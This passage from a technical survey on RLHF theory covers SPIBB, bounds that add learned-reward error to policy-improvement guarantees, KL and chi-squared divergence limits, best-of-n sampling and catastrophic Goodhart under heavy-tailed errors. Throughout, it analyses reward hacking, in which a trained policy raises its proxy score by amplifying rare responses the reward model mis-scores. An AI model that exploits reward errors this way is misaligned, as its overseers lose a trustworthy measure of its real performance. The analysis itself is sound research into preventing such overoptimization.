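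The SPIBB thresholds were 1 for the smaller logs and 3 for the larger ones. None of the proofs covers pseudo-counts, so these results are evidence about the helicopter task but don't guarantee improvement.

### Getting more from the same data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the guarantees as needing a substantial amount of data for each pair. Knowledge about the environment can reduce that amount. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. Engelen and colleagues let a developer declare which transitions share the same unknown probabilities, and they then pool the counts. If 50 pairs behave alike and each occurs 40 times, SPIBB can treat each pair as having 2,000 observations.

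They also remove actions that cannot be optimal. If an action's value under the luckiest possible outcomes is lower than the value the agent can secure under the unluckiest ones, the action can be ruled out without any data. In their tests, pooling and removal each improved data efficiency by up to about two orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. A more exact way to find removable actions was impractical because one solver took six hours on a single pair and another had not finished after 12 hours.

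The drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many pairs. The worst runs fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB, although a higher threshold reduced the problem. All the losses stayed within the permitted margins, but the margins were wide. In a simulated taxi task with $N = 200$, the permitted loss was about 2,895. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41 with $N = 200$ and 19 with $N = 1{,}000$.

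Counts are of little use for language models because a state is the whole text so far, and long texts almost never repeat. With any threshold above 1, SPIBB would copy the baseline nearly everywhere. Pooling would require a developer to know which contexts are alike, and Simão and colleagues say the current limitation of SPIBB methods is the lack of good ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. High-confidence evaluation is still possible because it needs only the probability ratios and scores of logged responses. It is informative as long as the coverage coefficient for whole responses is small compared with the number of responses in the log.

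## How errors in a learned reward enter the bound

The guarantees so far assume that the rewards in the data are the true rewards. RLHF optimizes the policy using only a proxy reward $\hat r$, so a surrogate bound limits the change in the proxy. Adding a term for the error in $\hat r$ gives a guarantee about the true reward $r$.

### An exact split of the true gain

Let $e = \hat r - r$ be the reward error, which is positive where the proxy overstates the true reward, and let $\hat J$ be a policy's average proxy reward. Every response has a true reward of $\hat r - e$. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives

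$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \underbrace{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\mu)}_{\text{proxy gain}} - \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e]\big).$$

If the error is defined as true minus proxy reward, the minus sign before the bracket becomes a plus. The split is exact for any two policies, however far apart they are.

Suppose the average proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the average overstatement rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The true gain is then 0.10, half the proxy gain. If the average overstatement had not changed, the proxy gain would have equaled the true gain.

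Measuring this correction requires true rewards for the new policy's responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a measurement for a language-model judge that scores answers by their estimated probability of being correct. An answer key gave the correctness of all 25,600 responses in a training run of Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the correction between any two steps was at most about 0.02. Without an answer key, a developer has to bound the correction instead.

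### One penalty for drift and one for reward error

The surrogate bounds hold for any reward function, including the proxy. Let $\hat L'_\mu(\pi)$ be the surrogate computed from proxy rewards. Combining the split with the quadratic bound of Qi and colleagues gives, for responses of $T$ tokens,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge \hat L'_\mu(\pi) - \underbrace{2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2}_{\text{drift}} - \underbrace{\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e]\big|}_{\text{reward error}},$$

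where $\xi$ is now the largest absolute *proxy* reward. In a discounted process, any of the earlier drift penalties can take the place of this one. The errors are then averages over the occupancy measures, and the reward-error term is divided by $1-\gamma$.

One way to limit the reward-error term uses the range of the error:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e]\big| \le (\max e - \min e)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) \le 2\max|e|\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu).$$

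*SUAF* (2026) uses the same general inequality to bound the error in advantage estimates carried over from an older policy. In a discounted process, the TV is the distance between the two occupancy measures over state-action pairs. It is at most $\bar D/(1-\gamma)$, because the change in visited states contributes up to $\gamma\bar D/(1-\gamma)$ and the change in actions contributes up to $\bar D$.

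The largest error is rarely known, since a reward model can be accurate on almost every response and badly wrong on one. The other limit needs only a typical error. Let $\rho = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability ratio of a complete response, and let $\bar e(x)$ be the average error on prompt $x$ under the reference policy. For each prompt, $\rho - 1$ averages to zero under $\mu$, so subtracting $\bar e(x)$ changes nothing:

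$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\rho-1)\,e\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\rho-1)(e-\bar e(x))\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e]\big| \le \sigma_\mu(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}, \qquad \sigma_\mu(e)^2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(e-\bar e(x))^2\big],$$

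where the chi-squared divergence is an average over prompts. The quantity $\sigma_\mu(e)$ is the standard deviation of the error among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

No tighter limit follows from those two numbers alone. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives the underlying formula, in which the chi-squared divergence equals the largest value, over all functions, of the squared difference between a function's averages under the two policies, divided by its variance under the reference. The worst-case error is a linear function of the probability ratio, so the proxy most overstates the responses whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Training pushes towards this pattern because it raises the probability of responses the proxy scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

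In the earlier example, a small reward error is enough to cancel the guaranteed gain. Halving the per-token risk of a fatal mistake in a 4,096-token solution gave a predicted gain of 0.181 and a drift penalty of 0.168, which left a guaranteed gain of 0.013. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' complete responses is 0.205. If a learned grader supplies the scores, the reward penalty is the square root of this divergence, 0.45, times the standard deviation of the grader's errors. The penalty cancels the guaranteed gain once that standard deviation passes 0.028. A grader that marks responses right or wrong reaches this level if it misjudges 8 in 10,000.

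The two penalties also tend to use different reference policies. The drift penalty measures distance from the rollout policy, but developers usually know the reward model's accuracy only on responses like the labelled ones, which typically come from the starting model. A guarantee for the whole run can add up the proxy gains of the individual updates, but the reward penalty must then use the chi-squared divergence from the policy that produced the labelled responses to the final policy.

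### A rare response with a large error

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the reward model overstates its reward by 10. All other scores are correct. The root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{10^{-6}\times 10^2} = 0.01$, which looks excellent. A new policy gives this response a probability of 0.1 and scales down all the others equally:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
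| TV | 0.1 |
| KL divergence (new from reference) | 1.06 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 10,000 |
| Average reward error under the reference | 0.00001 |
| Average reward error under the new policy | 1.0 |
| Chi-squared limit on the change, 0.01 × √10,000 | 1.0 |

The average error has grown by a factor of 100,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is now as large as the greatest gain any policy could achieve. The KL divergence of 1.06 nats is a poor indicator of an error this large, and heavy-tailed errors can make the mismatch worse. The chi-squared bound is almost equal to the actual error because, with only two kinds of response, the error is a linear function of the probability ratio.

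The range limit is also exact here, at 10 × 0.1, but calculating it requires knowing about the error of 10. Even the figure of 0.01 is hard to obtain, because a developer who checks 10,000 responses from the reference policy has a 1% chance of seeing the bad one and will otherwise measure an error of zero.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason to expect less damage in practice. In policy-gradient training, a response's own contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability, so training seldom amplifies a very rare response directly. They prove that if the mis-scored responses start with a total probability of at most

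$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2 t}},$$

then up to training time $t$, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies within a TV of $\epsilon$ of each other. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ limits the size of the vectors that describe the responses. The result applies to a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee holds only for a short time. For an error of 2 (the maximum in their setting, where rewards lie between −1 and 1), a starting probability of 10⁻⁶, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it holds until $t = 1.15$. Extending it by one unit of time requires a starting probability about 22,000 times smaller. The guarantee can be very pessimistic, since the same response would need hundreds of thousands of units of time to become likely if every response had its own parameter. But language models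 share parameters across responses. Shang and colleagues' equations include a term through which reinforcing one response raises the probability of similar ones, and a rare response can become common this way.

The chi-squared limit covers every policy at a given distance, including policies that training would never find. Work by Shang and colleagues suggests that the initial policy and the optimizer determine which errors matter. Some errors even help, because a low proxy score for a common but mediocre response can stop training from settling on it. Shang and colleagues also measure reward-model quality by weighting mistakes by expected harm. These measures typically predicted the results of RLHF better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

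### The transfer lemma for preference-trained rewards

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a version of the chi-squared limit to study overoptimization. They compare a response $a$ from the new policy with a response $b$ to the same prompt from the reference. The difference in average error is then the average of $e(a) - e(b)$, and their *transfer lemma* limits its average size:

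$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\mu}\big[|e(a)-e(b)|\big] \le \frac{2V_{\max}}{R_{\max}}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2 \approx \mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\mu}\big[(e(a)-e(b))^2\big].$$

Here $C$ is the coverage coefficient, which the paper writes as $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$ because it halves the chi-squared divergence. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between learned rewards.

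The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz to change the average over the new policy's responses into one over the reference's. The factor in front comes from clipping. Huang and colleagues clip learned reward differences at $\pm 2R_{\max}$ when they measure the error on the reference data, but the optimizer uses the unclipped values, so they have to allow for the rare cases where the two differ. Without clipping, the factor is 1.

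Two independent responses from the reference have a mean squared difference in error of $2\sigma_\mu(e)^2$, so the lemma without clipping gives a limit of $\sigma_\mu(e)\sqrt{2C}$, compared with the direct limit of $\sigma_\mu(e)\sqrt{C-1}$. For the rare response, these are 1.41 and 1.0. The gap matters most for small changes, because the direct limit falls to zero as the new policy approaches the reference, while the lemma's limit falls only to $1.41\,\sigma_\mu(e)$. It stays above zero because two responses from the same policy still have different errors. The lemma therefore can't certify small updates, but it was designed for comparing policies that may be far from the reference.

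### Why a smaller step does not restore the guarantee

A mixture policy follows a target policy with probability $\alpha$ and the reference otherwise, choosing once per response. Its TV from the reference and the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the reference are each $\alpha$ times the target policy's. Both bounds on the reward error are therefore first-order in $\alpha$, like the gain, while the drift penalty is second-order.

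The stay-or-leave example shows the difference. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for each step in state A and 0 after leaving. Now suppose that the state after leaving has a true reward of 1.2 per step, which the proxy misses. The table mixes the reference at each step with the policy that never leaves:

| $\alpha$ | Surrogate gain (proxy) | Drift error | Increase in reward error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
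| 1 | 25.25 | +25.00 | 59.70 | −9.45 |
| 0.1 | 2.525 | +0.132 | 3.157 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.2525 | +0.0013 | 0.3015 | −0.048 |

The true gain is the surrogate gain plus the drift error minus the increase in reward error. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the drift error almost irrelevant, but the surrogate gain and the increase in reward error both shrink only tenfold, and the update remains harmful at every step size. A trust region cannot fix this, because the update points in the wrong direction.

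A small step improves the true return when the surrogate's gain per unit of drift exceeds the reward error per unit of drift. For very small steps, the surrogate gains 25.25 per unit of $\alpha$, and the missing reward subtracts 25.0 times its size from that gain. If the true reward after leaving were below 1.01, small steps towards staying would be improvements despite the flawed proxy.

With the chi-squared limit, this comparison can be made without choosing a particular target. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, applied to the proxy, limits the proxy gain to $\sigma_\mu(\hat r)\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the errors vary as much as the proxy scores do among responses to the same prompt, the possible loss is at least as large as any possible proxy gain, so no policy is guaranteed to improve. If the proxy's standard deviation is 0.3 and the error's is 0.1, a policy is guaranteed to improve only if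 it achieves more than a third of the largest proxy gain available at its chi-squared distance.

Errors in estimated advantages have a similar first-order effect, as Achiam's bound showed. In *SUAF*, improvement is likewise reliable only when the gradient signal exceeds the error in the reused estimates. More rollouts can reduce sampling error, but not a reward model's mistakes. *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (2023) has a cruder penalty of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for advantages that are wrong by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 20, even for an update that barely changes the policy.

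Moving a policy further towards a high proxy reward can lower the true reward, even if the first step raised it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies families of policies in which a single parameter sets how strongly they favour the proxy. Under general conditions, as this parameter increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Where it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, each increase in the parameter raises the reward error by more than it raises the proxy reward.

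### What preference data leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores of responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any amount $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves every preference probability unchanged. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another does not mean that the second response is better.

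These constants do not affect the true gain, because both policies answer the same prompts and $b(x)$ cancels from the split, but they can distort careless measurements. Suppose a reward model's scores are 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest, with no other errors. The root-mean-square error is 5, but the standard deviation of the error within each prompt is zero, so the correct penalty is zero. The constants also stop cancelling if the developer scores the two policies on different sets of prompts.

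Even reward differences between responses to the same prompt can be undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons are meaningful only between items, or features of items, that the training comparisons connect. If nobody compares English answers with French ones, the data do not determine the reward gap between the two groups, and the reward model extrapolates it. The estimated change in reward when a policy moves from English to French answers then depends on that extrapolation.

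Labellers' habits can cause errors in the learned reward that a good statistical fit does not reveal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who fall back on defaults, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats, when they pay little attention. Some defaults fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the learned reward includes them. If careful judgment favours answer A by 0.5 but the default favours B by 0.8, labellers choose A only 43% of the time and the learned reward ranks B higher. More labels of the same kind make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error.

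### How many comparisons a guarantee needs

If the labels do follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, more data reduce the error. Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2 \le \frac{128\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\ln(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $M$ the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct up to a constant per prompt. The exponential reflects how little a very one-sided comparison reveals: if one response nearly always wins, another win says almost nothing about the size of its lead. Doubling $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 raises the limit by a factor of 218.

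For $R_{\max} = 1$, 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 69,000 divided by $n$. Half of it limits $\sigma_\mu(e)^2$, and the chi-squared limit then gives the number of comparisons that keep the reward penalty below 0.1:

| Change in the policy | Chi-squared divergence | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common-token shift at 1 token | 0.07 | 240,000 |
| The same shift at 10 tokens | 0.97 | 3.3 million |
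| The same shift at 100 tokens | 867 | 3 billion |
| Rare response raised to 0.1 | 10,000 | 35 billion |

The shift is the earlier one, from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constants are worst-case values, so the amount of data needed in practice may be much lower, but it grows in proportion to the chi-squared divergence whatever the constants are.

Better algorithms cannot eliminate the dependence on coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best policy as necessary and sufficient for learning one-step problems with a KL penalty from fixed data. For processes with several steps, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs in the worst case. This bound grows in proportion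 to a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy, and with the cube of the effective horizon.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, two responses each have probability $1/(2n)$ under the reference policy, but one is excellent and the other useless. For large $n$, about 14% of datasets with $n$ comparisons contain neither response. No method can tell from such a dataset which response is excellent, but an algorithm can still avoid favoring either. Liu finds that simply optimizing an estimated model can fail when many of the actions are rare in the data, whereas a pessimistic method, which lowers estimates backed by little data, does not. Penalizing chi-squared divergence is another way to be pessimistic.

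### Sampling error and reward shift in generalization bounds

Generalization bounds for RLHF limit the gap between a policy's measured score on a sample and its true performance. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, divide this gap into three parts. With rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, it is at most

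$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon_{\text{rms}}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\ell-\ell^\tau|\big]}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rms}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, $\ell$ is the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response, and $\ell^\tau$ is $\ell$ cut off at $\pm\tau$ to reduce noise. Tang and colleagues call $\sqrt{C}$ the "coverage coefficient".

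With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling part is 0.044. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and the policy has made the common-token shift at 100 tokens, the reward-shift part is 2.9. Using a hundred times as many prompts would reduce the sampling part to 0.0044 and leave the reward-shift part unchanged. More data would not reduce the clipping part either, but the developer can reduce it by raising $\tau$, which adds sampling noise. For these sample sizes, the bound is smallest when $\tau$ cuts off about 4.4% of the log-ratios.

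The reward-shift part bounds the error in a single policy's value, so it is $\varepsilon_{\text{rms}}$ even if the policy has not moved. For a gain, which is the difference between two policies' values, the average error cancels and the standard deviation is enough. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) makes a similar point in a different setting, where a formula based on the variance is tighter than one based on the mean square.

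The distribution of prompts can shift as well as the policy. Tang and colleagues show that $\sqrt{C}$ is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of those in use, the prompt factor is 1.35. Labelling more medical questions reduces this factor, but limiting the policy more tightly does not. Their theory also favours new prompts over extra responses to old ones. If every response takes the same resources and prompts take none, one response per prompt is best. If processing a prompt takes eight times the resources of generating a response, four responses per prompt is best.

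Other recent bounds have no reward-shift part because they take the reward as given. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that true rewards are available and depend linearly on known features. Under a further condition on how well the prompts cover those features, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates prompt-sampling error from response-sampling error for a fixed reward function, such as an automatic check of the answer. These results bound how much a measured score can change on new prompts under the same reward. As Shang and colleagues note, checkers can misread an answer, and unit tests never cover everything a program should do. A guarantee about the checker's score therefore still needs a reward-error term before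 it applies to correctness.

The reward-shift part falls if the reward model is trained on data closer to the new policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels by retraining the reward model during the run and weighting the old comparisons by how likely their responses are under the current policy. In summarization and chatbot experiments, retraining after every few updates significantly improved on the baselines. The method requires the starting model's probabilities for every labelled response, and it cannot correct scores for responses missing from the comparisons, such as the one with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

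## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

RLHF maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is the reference policy in this section. A policy can have a small KL divergence from $\pi_0$ and still make a rare response much more likely. The protection this penalty gives therefore depends on how common extreme reward errors are and how the developer estimates rewards where data are scarce.

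### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

For a single prompt, the penalized objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $\hat r = \beta\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

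$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum, and no policy can score more than $\beta\ln Z$. A fixed limit on KL, instead of a penalty, leads to a policy of the same form, with $\beta$ set so that the policy just meets the limit. (Several of the papers below write $1/\beta$ as $\eta$, or even as $\beta$.)

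In the earlier example, the starting model answers "No" to "Is 91 a prime number?" with probability 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for "No", the odds of that answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, and its probability becomes 0.92.

If the proxy rewards have a range of $R$, the formula keeps every probability ratio between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$, as Huang and colleagues note. The upper bound grows rapidly as the penalty weakens. For $R = 1$, it is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose a response has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy and gets a proxy score of 1 by mistake, while all other responses score 0. The optimal policy produces that response 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

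In theory, resetting the reference model has the same effect as weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the formula repeatedly and finds that $k$ stages, each trained to its optimum with the previous stage's policy as its reference, end at the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller $\beta$. The formula cannot explain that difference because it describes only where training would end.

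### A ceiling on the gain

The maximum of $\beta\ln Z$ also limits how much any policy can gain. Subtracting the starting model's average reward from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(\hat r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r])/\beta}\big].$$

A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if the logarithm on the right is at most $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ for every $\beta$, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The inequality holds for any positive $\beta$, whatever penalty the developer used, and $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ makes the right-hand side smallest:

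$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this limit and uses it to explain why measured proxy gains often grow with the square root of KL. A policy can gain at most $2\sigma$ at 2 nats and $4\sigma$ at 8 nats. If the scores are normally distributed, $\pi_\beta$ reaches the limit exactly, so no algorithm can gain more at the same KL. If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), the limit has an extra term proportional to KL.

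The square-root limit caps improvement but does not guarantee any. A policy can diverge far from its reference without any gain, as with the new greeting in an earlier example. The same limit applies to losses, so a KL of 2 nats also allows a fall of $2\sigma$.

Applied to the reward *error*, however, the limit does give a guarantee. If the error $e = \hat r - r$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_e$, its average can rise by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so

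$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Mroueh's transfer from proxy to true reward instead gives an upper limit. For the policy $\pi_\beta$ that is optimal for the proxy,

$$\text{true gain} \le \text{proxy gain} - \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{(e-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e])/\beta}\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that would be optimal for the true reward at the same $\beta$. The subtracted term is large if the proxy overstates the responses that $\pi^*$ favours. Mroueh assumes that the term is at least some constant $\delta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$ and concludes that the true gain is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)} - \delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$. This resembles the rise and fall of overoptimization, but the two divergences belong to different policies, so the expression does not predict how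 the true reward changes as one policy drifts.

Suppose that, among the starting model's responses, the true reward and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy for the proxy is 2.5 nats from the starting model, with a proxy gain of 5 and a true gain of 4. The guarantee gives a lower limit of $5 - \sqrt{5} \approx 2.76$ on the true gain, and Mroueh's result gives an upper limit of 4.5.

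Using the error's standard deviation in place of $\sigma_e$ can produce a false guarantee. In the previous section's example of a one-in-a-million response with an error of 10, the standard deviation is 0.01. Using it would give a limit of 0.015 on the damage at a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, but the actual damage was 1.0. The smallest valid $\sigma_e$ for this error is 1.9, which gives a limit of 2.8.

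### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There is no training, and the drift has an exact formula. Let $u$ be a response's rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniform under the starting model. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the probability ratio. Integrating gives

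$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1.$$

The same density gives the probability that the chosen response outscores a fresh one from the starting model, which is $n/(n+1)$, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows. The last two columns assume normally distributed scores and are in standard deviations:

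| $n$ | KL | Chi-squared | Win rate | Average gain | Ceiling from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.800 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.941 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

KL grows with the logarithm of $n$, while chi-squared grows in proportion to $n$, so they give very different limits on the reward error. At $n = 1{,}000$, the chi-squared limit allows the average error to rise by 22 standard deviations, and the KL limit allows 3.4. The KL limit is tighter if the errors are close to normal, but the chi-squared limit holds whenever their variance is finite.

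Best-of-$n$ also cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, a safeguard that the KL divergence does not show. With $n = 1{,}000$, the one-in-a-million response with an error of 10 appears at most once in 1,000 answers on average, so it raises the average error by at most 0.01. A trained policy with the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats could produce that response more than 40% of the time.

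When scores tie, both formulas become upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL can level off while the formula keeps rising. For the question about 91, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats, because the best the procedure can do is always answer "No", but the formula gives 3.6 at $n = 100$. *BoNBoN* argues that the formula is almost exact for language models because each complete response is so improbable. That argument holds only if the scores distinguish the responses. A pass-or-fail grader produces many ties however long the responses are. If a fraction $p$ of responses pass and ties are broken at random, the KL cannot exceed $\ln(1/p)$.

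### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The square-root limit fails if extreme scores are too common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

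Their proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\hat r > t)} \le \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(\hat r > t)} \qquad (t > c).$$

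If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence does not go to zero. The construction also applies to language models token by token, because the text so far determines the state and the reward depends only on the finished text.

As an example, let the proxy score exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. Its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Every policy in this table gains 10 in average proxy reward:

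| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | KL | Chi-squared | Largest gain at this KL for a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.68 | 4,500 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.098 | 45,000 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.00067 | 0.013 | 440,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 0.0000067 | 0.00019 | 44 million | 0.017 |

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, it changes by at most the probability in the second column, so the proxy gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In their theorem, "catastrophic" means that the policy is no better than the starting model, not that it is much worse.

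A KL limit is so permissive here because the divergence needed to raise a response to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calculates how far a fixed limit allows a response with starting probability $p$ to rise. Under a KL limit, the new probability is on the order of $1/\ln(1/p)$, and under a chi-squared limit it is on the order of $\sqrt p$. A KL limit of 1 nat allows a response to rise from 10⁻⁶ to 0.095, or from 10⁻¹² to 0.043. From the same starting probabilities, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows rises to only about 0.001 and 0.000001, respectively.

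With heavy tails, the penalized objective also has no optimum, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow without limit. They consider the problem more likely when a developer holds KL at a target value, because the policy can then raise its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme.

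### When weakening the penalty helps

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed under the starting model and the true reward has no upper limit.

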